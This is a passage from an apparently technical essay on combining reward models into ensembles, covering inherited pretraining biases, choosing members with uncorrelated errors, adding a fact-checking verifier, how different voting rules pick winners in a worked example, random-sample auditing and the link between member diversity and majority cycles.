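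Pretraining explains some of the differences between reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both base models on the same preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built on. An ensemble with several base models can offset these biases, but not errors that come from the preference data.

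### Choosing members that fail differently

Using separately pretrained reward models is a sensible start, but in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments these models still shared biases, such as rewarding lists. Preference data collected from different annotators with different instructions might reduce biases that come from the labels. None of these studies isolates that effect in an ensemble of reward models.

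A weaker member can be worth adding if it makes different mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. A majority vote combining both kinds was the most accurate on one dataset, at 71.3%, but on another it scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of their diversity by 25 to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A developer needs correct labels to find such swaps, and selecting for diversity alone can make a panel less accurate. In an example Li and colleagues construct, a panel's diversity rises by 14% and its error by 25%.

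A different kind of verifier, such as a program that runs code or a person who checks sources, is more likely to catch errors that reward models miss, but the reward models may still outvote it. Suppose a fact-checker joins M1, M2 and M3 and gives 5 points each to A, B and C and 1 point each to D and E.

| Rule | Winner without the fact-checker | Winner with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E | E |
| Borda count | E | E |
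| Pairwise majority | E | E |
| Minimax regret | E | E |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | E | E |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | E | C |
| Minimum | E | C |

Pessimistic rules can reject E if even one reward model gives it a low score. A developer who prefers another rule can use the fact-checker to veto responses before the vote, which removes D and E. That leaves A, B and C, which again form a cycle at the top of the majority ranking. With a veto, the fact-checker's mistakes can also exclude good responses.

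If checking every response is too expensive, it makes sense to check a random sample of those the rule selects, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. If 5% of the selected responses are bad in the way E is, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

### More diverse members, more cycles?

Choosing members that share fewer errors may produce more majority cycles. This is an inference, since none of these studies measures both shared errors and cycles in the same ensemble. The earlier toy calculation shows how it could happen. In that calculation, each of three members copies a common ranking with some probability and otherwise ranks at random. If the common ranking is also random, the correlation between two members' votes on a pair is the square of the copying probability.

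| Probability of copying | Correlation between votes | Effective size | Chance of a cycle among three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.6% |

Real ensembles could behave differently. Members that make independent but small errors about responses of clearly different quality would rarely form a cycle.

If the trade-off is real, it is usually worth accepting when the reward models all estimate one true score. A developer can detect a cycle from the scores and choose a rule to resolve it, but can't detect a shared error from them. Frequent cycles don't prove that the models are independent, however, since M1, M2 and M3 form a cycle over A, B and C but all overrate E.
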